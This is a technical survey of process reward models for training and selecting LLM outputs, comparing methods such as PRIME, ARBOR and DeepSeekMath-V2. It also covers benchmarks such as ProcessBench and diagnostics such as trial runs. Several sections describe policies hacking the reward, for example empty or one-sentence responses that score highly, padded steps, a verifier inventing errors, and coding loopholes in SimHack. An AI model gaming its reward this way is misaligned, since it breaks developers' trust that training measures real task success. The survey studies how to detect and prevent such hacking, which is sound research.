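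Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token and $\beta$ sets the scale. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a token earns about 0.035 if its probability under the scorer is twice its probability under the reference. The token rewards add up to the solution's score, which training raises for right solutions and lowers for wrong ones. Tokens typical of right solutions therefore earn positive rewards without any step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* didn't improve such a scorer.

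In each training step, the policy generates several solutions to each problem, which are checked against the answer key. The scorer trains on the results, and the policy trains on the reward from that check plus the token rewards.

To test whether the updates mattered, Cui and colleagues tried a scorer already trained on 500,000 extra examples. Its accuracy rose when they updated it, but when they kept it frozen, it started out accurate and became steadily worse at telling the policy's right solutions from its wrong ones. A scorer that started as a copy of the policy, initially giving every token a reward of zero, did better still. The scorer's size made little difference to a 7-billion-parameter policy, which reached average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% with scorers of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

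The researchers added PRIME to four training algorithms. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, and RLOO uses the average reward of the other solutions in the group as its baseline. These are average accuracies on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 training steps:

| Algorithm | Answer key only | Key + PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
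| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

(The paper gives 36.9% for RLOO with the key only, but the seven scores in that row average 38.1%. The gain is therefore 2.9 points and not 4.1.)

With RLOO, PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so training time fell by about half. For a model that writes long solutions, PRIME added only about 18% to the time per step, because generating text takes most of that time. PRIME was also much faster than VinePPO, which estimates the value of partial solutions from fresh rollouts. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME reached 18.8% on MATH-500 in 1.2 hours, while VinePPO took 13.9 hours to reach 18.4%.

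It's less clear that the gain comes from judging individual tokens. Let $v_\phi(y_{<t})$ be the sum of the token rewards before token $t$, and $v_\phi(y)$ the sum for the whole solution. In the simplest version of PRIME, with no discount on later rewards, the advantage is

$$A_t = r_o(y) + v_\phi(y) - v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

where $r_o(y)$ is the reward from the answer key. As in potential-based shaping, the last term acts only as a baseline. What remains is the key's reward plus $v_\phi(y)$, a learned score for the whole solution.

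Cui and colleagues tested the same formula without $v_\phi(y)$, using the scorer only as a baseline, and it did much worse. So PRIME's advantage over a plain baseline seems to come from an up-to-date outcome score. Gao and colleagues found that adding an ORM to the answer key made no difference, but they kept the ORM fixed. PRIME's score may also help by distinguishing between solutions that get the same mark from the answer key, such as two wrong solutions of which only one resembles correct ones. Giving every token the scorer's total for the whole solution would test whether the token rewards add anything more.

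The PRIME paper describes its method as a form of potential-based shaping, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the final potential, $v_\phi(y)$, differs between solutions to the same problem. PRIME's protection against reward hacking comes from the answer key, which is used to correct the scorer at every training step. In a longer, 800-step run, PRIME stayed stable and finished 3.7 points ahead of RLOO trained with the answer key alone.

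### Gating process rewards on the outcome

PURE kept training stable by checking answers on a tenth of its problems. A stricter arrangement is gating, which pays a process reward only if the outcome is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses it to train judge models, which compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better one. Apart from a penalty for a malformed output, the reward is

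$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is right} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ depends on how closely the critique matches a human one and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Since most training examples have no human critique, a second model learns to predict the match. The researchers found that this model lost accuracy during training if they froze it and stayed accurate if they kept updating it, much as Cui and colleagues had found for PRIME.

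Judges trained without a process reward averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks. An ungated process reward raised this to 62.8%, and gating raised it to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8% for the gated version, but again the individual scores have a lower average.) Gating therefore accounted for about 0.6 of the 1.8-point gain. The full method added 26% to training time for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

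A judge has only two options, so it can often choose correctly for bad reasons. In leading models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, whereas correct answers on MATH-500 very rarely came from invalid reasoning. A process reward therefore has more to add for judges than for models that solve math problems with definite answers.

In the invented example, gating gives no reward to solution C, which never reaches an answer. But it also gives no reward to the wrong attempts in the hard group, even those that start well. Gating therefore removes the help that process scores were supposed to give when no solution is right.

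Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, chose not to gate for this reason. Their agent searches for documents to answer questions, and it can find useful evidence but still make a mistake later. To score a search, they have the policy draw an intermediate conclusion several times with the retrieved passages and several times without. They estimate reliability from the policy's uncertainty in each case, and the score is the improvement in estimated reliability with the passages. They average the scores over an attempt, which keeps the process reward between −1 and 1, so extra searches can't add up to an unlimited reward.

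The agent averaged 69.3% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for HiPRAG, which gates its process reward. The agent also made 6.8% fewer searches than HiPRAG. The two methods score searches differently, so the 2.1-point difference doesn't measure the effect of gating alone. The extra conclusions add computation during training, although the agent doesn't need them afterwards.

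### Fading process rewards out

Another option is to use process rewards early in training and then remove them. Zhao, Cao and Hu tested this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026) on an agent that edits film trailers. The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, had to select shots, order them, trim them into a rough cut, or finish a cut with sound and transitions. The researchers trained it for 50 updates on 716 such tasks.

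A program scored the first two kinds of task by comparing the result with the real trailer. A language model contributed to the scores for rough cuts and supplied the whole score for fine cuts. The process reward came from a different language model, which judged every turn three times. For turn $t$ of attempt $i$, the advantage was

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

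The process term compares a turn's score with the scores of the same turn in other attempts at the task. It doesn't add up the scores of later turns, so summation can't explain what went wrong.

With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then tried keeping $\lambda$ at 0.5 until update 20 and reducing it to zero by update 30. These are the scores on 81 tasks from films that weren't in the training set, along with the share of attempts that ran out of their budget:

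| Training | Select shots | Order shots | Rough cut | Fine cut | Overall | Ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, faded out | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

(The 0.46 is worked out from the overall score.)

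The agent trained with the fixed weight kept inspecting the footage and often never submitted an edit. It made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for the agent trained on outcomes alone. A judge that scores single turns is unlikely to penalize another inspection, because each one can look sensible on its own.

Fading gave the best overall score, but nearly nine-tenths of its lead over outcome-only training came from the fine cuts. These were the longest tasks, and their attempts mixed good and bad turns the most. Before training, the judge rated 36% of fine-cut turns as bad, compared with 9% to 12% for the other tasks. Outcome-only GRPO can't separate the good turns in an attempt from the bad ones.

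The process scores seem to have helped here, because even the fixed weight beat outcome-only training on fine cuts. The agent trained with a fading weight still looked at more footage than the outcome-only agent, but it usually finished. The evidence is thin, though, because the test had 26 fine-cut tasks, all 81 tasks came from six films, and a language model supplied the fine-cut scores.

Scoring the steps also takes many judgments. An attempt with 82 turns, the average for the fixed-weight agent, needs almost 250. Fading removes the need for judging for the rest of training, but the developer has to know when to do it. Zhao, Cao and Hu chose their fading window after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. Choudhury's household agent declined only after 400 steps, so the right window probably varies a lot between tasks.

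### Search agents and groups with the same outcome

Results from search agents give less reason to expect that finer credit will help. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, May 2026) compared Search-R1, an outcome-only method that rewards an exact match with the right answer, with three methods that credit individual steps. GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took from similar situations. Tree-GRPO branches an attempt partway through and compares the branches. IGPO rewards each search for raising the policy's own probability of the right answer. None of these methods uses a trained PRM, so the comparison is about step-level credit in general.

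The researchers ran all four in the same software on the same 9,000 questions. They used three base models and two formats for search commands, one called Hermes and the other a simpler style based on XML tags. These are average accuracies on five benchmarks:

| Model and format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
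| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, XML | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |

Outcome-only training performed best in three of the five settings. It lost only when a model already trained on the Hermes format had to use the XML style.

IGPO resembles a progress reward in which the policy is its own prover, and its results varied the most. With the base model, the agent ended up searching once per question, and accuracy was only 29.7%. Zhao, Ding and colleagues think the probability a weak model assigns to the right answer is too noisy to show whether a search helped.

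Better retrieval didn't necessarily produce better answers, either. On another set of questions, the agent trained with GiGPO retrieved 49.6% of the supporting documents, compared with 37.2% for the outcome-only agent, but their accuracies were nearly equal, at 63.5% and 64.0%.

The collection of documents made a bigger difference than the training method. The standard copy of Wikipedia lacked 295,331 supporting documents, so the agent couldn't find the evidence it needed for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. In outcome-only training, it got 1,697 of these right at least once anyway, probably from memory or by guessing. For 866 of them, some attempts were right and others wrong, and training reinforced the searches in the attempts that happened to be right. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Checked answers therefore keep rewards reliable only if the task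 can't easily be solved without the skill that training is meant to teach.

The case for process rewards is stronger when every attempt at a question has the same outcome, because the answer key then gives GRPO no training signal. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO can't help much, since they also assign credit based on differences in outcome.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*ARBOR*, June 2026) found that 41% to 48% of the groups in their search-agent training gave no signal for this reason. Their method adds a process reward based on written criteria. An external language model reads better and worse attempts at a question and writes criteria for good searching, such as stopping once the evidence is sufficient. Training keeps a criterion only while it distinguishes between attempts and its scores correlate with answer quality, so the criteria change along with the policy.

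At each step, the external model compares pairs of attempts under two of the current criteria. Each resulting score, minus the group's average, is multiplied by 0.1 and added to the answer reward. This made 32% to 42% of the uninformative groups informative. For Qwen3-8B, the share of groups in which every attempt was wrong and received the same reward fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

These are average accuracies on four benchmarks, as judged by a language model:

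| Model | GRPO | ARBOR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.8% | 62.8% |

The gains in exact matches were smaller, between 1.5 and 2.0 points. The same language model judged these answers and supplied the process reward, though the trend was the same with a second judge. DAPO, which discards the uninformative groups, did not consistently improve on GRPO.

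In ARBOR, the answer key still helps decide which criteria are kept. When each criterion was discarded after one use, the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with plain GRPO. With fixed criteria written from each question and its reference answer, it did 4.1 points worse. A process reward can add information where the answer key gives none, but here it worked reliably only after the key had helped filter the criteria on other questions.

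A small weight gives little protection in these groups. Suppose four wrong attempts get criterion scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. After centring and multiplying by 0.1, their process rewards are 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, about 0.035, gives advantages of roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A weight of 1 would give the same advantages. This example leaves out ARBOR's shrinking of negative scores. If the external model scores an empty but tidy attempt highest, the update can reinforce it almost as strongly as it would reinforce a right answer in another group.

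The method also needs many calls to the external model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues limited the comparisons so that their number grows in proportion to the group size rather than its square. They trained on only 2,000 questions, so it isn't clear how well the criteria would keep working in a much longer run.

### Grading whole proofs

A final-answer key is of little use when the task is to prove a given statement, because the conclusion is already in the question and a policy could copy it without proving anything. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws. DeepSeek had avoided learned rewards for reasoning in R1, but it had no rule-based check for proofs to use in their place.

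The researchers trained a language model, the verifier, to read a whole proof, describe any problems in it and grade it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof gets 0. A typical PRM scores each step without access to what follows, but the verifier can detect a missing case or a proof that stops too early, so an empty opening sentence shouldn't get a good grade. The verifier also doesn't need a definition of a step. However, training uses only one grade for the whole proof, which doesn't show which part was at fault.

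To train the verifier, mathematicians graded a sample of proofs written for 17,503 competition problems. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade and the mathematician's. This allowed a new form of cheating, in which the verifier could correctly give a proof 0, invent an error to justify the grade, and still get full reward.

The researchers therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reports exist and justify its grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before. Because the same meta-verifier was used for training and measurement, some of the rise may only reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rewards.

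The policy had to write a proof and then grade it. If the format was correct, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's grade and $R_{\text{self}}$ depends on the accuracy and quality of the policy's assessment of its own proof. If that assessment has no other faults, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade | Policy's own grade | Reward |
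|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a problem is too hard for the policy, it can usually get a reward of at most 0.24, for reporting that its proof has failed. In a group where every proof is wrong, the update therefore favours honest assessments. A summed or minimum PRM score could favour empty steps in the same situation.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the researchers had to retrain the verifier. At first, mathematicians graded the new proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. Later the researchers automated the grading. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. A proof got the lowest grade that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no problems. The researchers discarded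 unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced all human grading, and its grades agreed well with the experts' in spot checks.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't rely on the verifier's grading. The results reflect selection as well as training, because the system began each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof (4,096 in total), then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

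The proofs had no answer key, so their reward came from judging the reasoning. But the judgments were of whole proofs and were anchored in expert grades, so they don't support summing step scores. The results also don't show how much the meta-verifier or the retraining contributed to the policy's improvement.

### A few rounds of search

A developer can also limit how much training depends on a PRM by using it to find good solutions and then training the policy to imitate them. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with small models and Monte Carlo tree search. The policy wrote each step in words and as Python code, and the search kept only steps whose code ran. Code that runs can still calculate the wrong thing.

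The training data came from 747,000 problems with known answers, over four rounds. According to *(논문 요약) rStar-Math*, a Korean summary of the paper, a step's value in the first two rounds depended on whether the solutions that passed through it reached the right answer. In the last two, the values came from a trained scorer, which Guan and colleagues call a process preference model. It is trained on pairs of better and worse solutions, so it only has to rank them correctly, without an exact value for each step. In each round, the policy was trained on the two highest-valued solutions to each problem.

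The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model reached 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME after the fourth round. The model also used the scorer to guide its search on these problems, so the figures reflect both training and selection. Much of the gain from training probably came from the answer key, which supplied the step values in the first two rounds and marked which solutions were right. The scorer could still help by finding right solutions to problems that the policy rarely solves on its own.

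DeepSeek tried a similar cycle of search and training for R1 but couldn't get repeated improvement. Guan and colleagues' setting was easier in some ways, because their solutions were shorter and divided naturally into blocks of code. They also stopped after four rounds. Even so, their search takes a lot of compute, because it generates millions of solutions and the policy is trained to imitate at most two per problem.

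## Which tests predict a process reward model's value for each use?

Developers usually report how well a new PRM finds the first wrong step in a solution and how accurate it makes best-of-N. The policy stays fixed in both tests. A PRM can do well on them and still ruin a training run, as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did when Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score as the only reward.

### Finding the first error

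The usual test of error-finding is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It consists of 3,400 solutions by twelve open language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five annotators agreed.

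One of the problems is to find a whole number $n$ from 0 to 180 for which $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Its third step then uses the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180° - \theta)$, which leads to 28° instead of 152°. A PRM gets credit only if it identifies that step as the first error. Later steps don't count, because it is debatable whether valid algebra on a wrong number is right or wrong.

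If $a$ is the PRM's accuracy on solutions with an error and $b$ its accuracy on solutions without one, the overall score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This harmonic mean is low when a PRM does poorly on either correct solutions or flawed ones. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions on Omni-MATH but located only 4.0% of the errors, so its F1 was 7.7.

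To identify the first error in a solution, the tester also needs a cutoff below which a step's score counts as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses 0.5. A fixed cutoff suits scores that estimate whether a step is correct. But if the score estimates the probability of eventually solving the problem, it can accurately be 0.3 throughout the early steps of a flawless solution to a hard problem, and a 0.5 cutoff would produce a false alarm.

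This may explain why Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on soft rollout labels passed 93.3% of the sound solutions on GSM8K but only 29.2% on OlympiadBench, where a PRM trained on human labels passed 87.3%. A low F1 can therefore mean that a PRM estimates something other than step correctness.

ProcessBench matches the training method in *Save the Good Prefix* more closely than it matches any other real use, because that method needs only the position of the first error in a wrong solution. Even there, F1 isn't quite the right measure, because it treats a guess that is too early the same as one that is too late, and only the late guess makes the method reward a wrong step.

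### Why best-of-N gives a different ranking

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems on which the PRM's top choice has the right final answer, however the solution got there. Zhang and colleagues put four PRMs through both tests. All four started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and differed in their training data:

| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8, average of seven benchmarks | ProcessBench F1 |
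|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model, new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data came last on both tests. The other three PRMs ranked in opposite orders on the two tests, although only one point separated them at best-of-8. None of the four beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. A perfect selector would have scored 74.7%.

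Part of the disagreement comes from solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues found that these made up 3.5% of right-answer solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. If a sample contains one such solution and seven with wrong answers, an exact error-finder gives all eight a low minimum score, so its scores don't favour the first. A scorer that only detects plausible answers ranks that solution highest, and best-of-N counts this as a success.

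Most PRMs accept solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM found the wrong step in such solutions from ProcessBench. On average across the four problem sets, the PRM trained on human labels found it 38% of the time and the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels 4%. Only the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, found it more than half the time (54% and 58%).

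Zhang and colleagues also looked at where each PRM put its lowest step score. For four open PRMs, it fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so under the minimum rule a solution's score often reflected its answer rather than its reasoning. They regard this as a drift towards outcome scoring, caused by developers tuning their PRMs for best-of-N. For success-probability scores, though, this is partly expected, because once a solution has committed to a wrong answer, its true chance of success is zero and no earlier step can score lower.

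A large difference in error-finding can make little difference to choosing answers. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, reached 68.9% at best-of-8 with a ProcessBench F1 of 38.9, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 69.3% with an F1 of 78.3. Either is a reasonable choice for someone who only wants right final answers, but the F1 matters if they also want to show students the working.

A best-of-N test is therefore a fair measure of a reward model's value for best-of-N selection, provided the test uses the same policy and N as the final system. The choice of problems matters too. On GSM8K, majority voting already got 96.7% and a perfect selector would have got 98.1%, so the test could show an improvement of at most 1.4 points.

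A result at one N is also weak evidence about results at a larger N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, with robot-control models, selection picked overrated candidates more often as N grew. Picking at random among the high scorers, rather than always taking the top one, helped only modestly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a pre-deployment check that focuses on the upper tail of the scores, from which best-of-N selects. That check also needs independently verified answers.

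### One pair of scorers in selection and training

Gadetsky and colleagues tested two closely matched PRMs, first in selection and then in reinforcement learning. They trained both from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the solutions in PRM800K, using the human labels for the supervised PRM and neither labels nor an answer key for the unsupervised one.

Its training signal came from the probabilities that the language model gives to a "correct" or "incorrect" marker after each step. The guess that a solution first goes wrong at step $j$ scores

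$$S(j) = \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+} + \log p_j^{-},$$

where $p_t^{+}$ is the probability of "correct" after step $t$ and $p_j^{-}$ that of "incorrect" after step $j$. The researchers put about 13 solutions into one prompt, so that the earlier ones, with their guessed labels, served as examples for the later ones. The PRM learned by reinforcement learning to make guesses with high scores. This training had a loophole of its own: the score could be high whenever all the solutions in a batch had the same label, such as "no error". The researchers closed it with a penalty on batches in which such guesses dominated.

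On ProcessBench, the unsupervised PRM had an average F1 of 48.4, compared with 37.2 for the same language model judging one solution at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues give no score for the supervised PRM, but it would probably have scored higher, since Zhang and colleagues reached 56.5 with PRM800K labels and a model half the size.

At best-of-8 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1% on three benchmarks and the supervised PRM averaged 60.0%. Eight other PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Two of these, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, differed by 0.6 points, although they are 47 points apart on ProcessBench.

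Selection made more difference with a weak policy. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 14.6% with one solution to 31.7% with 256, and the best search method beat the majority vote by 6.9 points. The same method made larger policies worse.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PURE, the minimum-based method from *Stop Summation*. They ran each combination of policy and reward with three random seeds. These are average accuracies on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench:

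| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 47.7% | 52.6% | 43.2% |
| Supervised PRM | Collapsed early | Collapsed early | 45.8%* |
| Supervised PRM + 10% of the key | 47.2%* | Collapsed early | 46.5%* |
| Unsupervised PRM | 48.6%* | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Unsupervised PRM + 10% of the key | 48.2%* | 54.1% | 47.2% |

(An asterisk means that at least one run later collapsed, and that the figure comes from the last checkpoint before reward hacking.)

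The supervised and unsupervised PRMs had best-of-8 scores only 0.1 points apart, which did not predict how differently they would perform in reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the supervised PRM failed within 50 iterations, too soon to evaluate the policy. With the unsupervised PRM, the same model finished all 532 iterations without any sign of reward hacking and reached 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% when trained on the answer key.

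On Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs failed. Around iteration 30, the policy trained with the supervised PRM began to write empty or nearly empty responses. In the runs where this happened, a response of two line breaks could earn about 0.65. The policy trained with the unsupervised PRM lasted until around iteration 100, then learned to write one correct sentence and stop. Asked for the sum of the solutions of $|2n-7| = 3$, it explained that there were two cases, $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, and went no further. The PRM gave this 0.99. This is much the same weakness as with Tiwari and colleagues' empty sentence, although this response does start on the problem.

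The answer key gave less protection than *Stop Summation* had reported. Adding it for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the supervised PRM's collapses, and on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B a collapse came earlier with the key than without it.

The two PRMs differed in their labels and in how they learned from them, so to find out why the unsupervised PRM held up better, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third. It learned by ordinary supervised training, like the first PRM, but from labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. On Qwen2.5-7B, the empty responses disappeared, but the policy still hacked the reward by writing its entire solution as one long step, which left only one chance of a low score. The kind of failure therefore seems to depend mostly on the labels. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained why the human labels make an empty response score well, and they leave open why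 the unsupervised PRM is more robust. A single pair of PRMs is too little evidence to conclude that unsupervised labels are safer in general.

### Accurate scores that barely vary

Training can also disappoint without any reward hacking, because the scores give the policy too little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks correctly. Reward variance measures how much its rewards differ among the outputs a policy tends to write for the same prompt. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

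$$V^{-1/3},$$

where $V$ is the reward variance at the start, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the rewards are.

If all the rewards are close to the average, all the advantages are small, and each update barely changes the policy.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four solutions, and two scorers rate them as follows:

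| Solution | True quality | Flat scorer | Spread-out scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.1 |

The flat scorer ranks all six pairs correctly, and its scores have a variance of 0.0005. The spread-out scorer ranks five of the six correctly, reversing solutions 2 and 3, and its scores have a variance of 0.085. Both scorers pick solution 1, so they are equally good for choosing among these four solutions. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

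If training can adjust the probability of each solution separately, quality initially improves more than ten times as fast with the spread-out scorer, even though it is less accurate. The initial improvement is proportional to the sum of four products, one for each solution. Each product is the score's difference from the average score times the quality's difference from the average quality. The sum is 0.034 for the flat scorer and 0.36 for the spread-out one.

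Standard GRPO stretches the flat scores by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In this example, which has no noise, that would give the flat scorer advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and its perfect ranking would make it the better teacher. But in preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues multiplied the rewards by a constant and saw the same trends as before. They point out that a gradient estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise when the variance is low, and that scaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. A real PRM's scores are also imprecise, and an error of 0.03 is enough to reorder the flat scorer's neighbouring solutions.

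Their main experiments used general instructions and treated a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with five learned reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking but shrank the differences between rewards, which gave it a low variance. Despite its perfect accuracy, it raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward, which also had a fairly low variance. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

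After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers deliberately made accurate but low in variance, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy reduces the gain. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

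Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the scorer. For example, a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy succeeds. That is 0.25 on a problem the policy solves half the time and about 0.01 on one it solves once in a hundred attempts. A PRM's scores also vary little if it gives nearly every step of an easy problem 0.98. A public benchmark therefore can't supply the variance, and a developer has to measure it on the policy's own solutions to the training problems.

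Benchmarks for preference reward models show a similar gap. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. The differences between the policies may be noise, but a 13-point lead on the benchmark clearly didn't improve the policy much. *RewardBench 2* suggests also considering how well a reward model matches the policy.

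### What a trial run can show

The most direct test for training is a short training run with a policy and problems like those of the real run. It should track accuracy on held-out problems with known answers, because the process reward can rise while the results get worse, as it did with the film-trailer agent of Zhao and colleagues. Reward, KL divergence and response length are also worth plotting, because collapse in Gadetsky and colleagues' runs came with a sudden rise in the first two and a sharp drop in the third. Reading a few dozen high-scoring solutions would have exposed the empty ones at once.

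A bad result from a short trial run is much more informative than a good one, because some failures appear late. The supervised PRM failed before iteration 50 with one policy and after several hundred iterations with a smaller one, so a 100-iteration trial would have caught only the first failure.

Repeating the trial gives only a rough estimate of when reward hacking will begin. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied coding tasks with loopholes in the reward, without PRMs. It recorded 325 training runs and noted when at least half of a policy's attempts first exploited a loophole. Policies that exploited loopholes more often at the start didn't necessarily reach that point sooner, and runs with identical settings reached it at different times. The median onset in five full runs differed from the median in further runs with the same settings by 24% on average. A simulator fitted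 to ten runs of a much smaller model cut the error to 11%. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts per problem also moved the onset. A trial run therefore has to use the planned settings, since a run with gentler settings may look safe only because of those settings.

Several tests need less compute than a trial run and can rule out a PRM before any training. A developer can pad finished solutions and recompute the return, or score an empty response, a restated question and a single opening sentence. Tiwari and colleagues have released their edited solutions as PRM-BiasBench. None of these tests covers the new text a policy generates as it is trained to increase its reward, so a PRM that passes them still needs the trial run.

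The table sets out what each use requires. "Selection" means best-of-N unless it mentions search.

| Requirement | Importance for selection | Importance for training | Test that would reveal a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ordering of solutions to one problem | Essential, especially among the top scores | Important, but a few wrong pairs do little harm if the scores are well spread | Best-of-N against a majority vote, with the intended policy and N |
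| Reliability on unusual text | Low at small N, higher at large N and in search | Essential, because training makes rare high-scoring text common | For selection, accuracy as N rises. For training, a trial run that tracks true accuracy |
| Bounded return | None, unless the system adds up step scores | Essential | Pad finished solutions with filler and see whether the return rises |
| Sensitivity to progress | Low for complete solutions, higher in search | High, above all on problems where every answer is wrong | Score empty responses, restated questions and correct openings that stop |
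| Spread of scores | None for best-of-N, some for weighted voting | High | Variance of the returns among the policy's own solutions to each training problem |
| Low cost | Matters for every question a user asks, and grows with N | Matters for every solution in the run, possibly millions | Time per scored solution, and the share of a training step spent on scoring |
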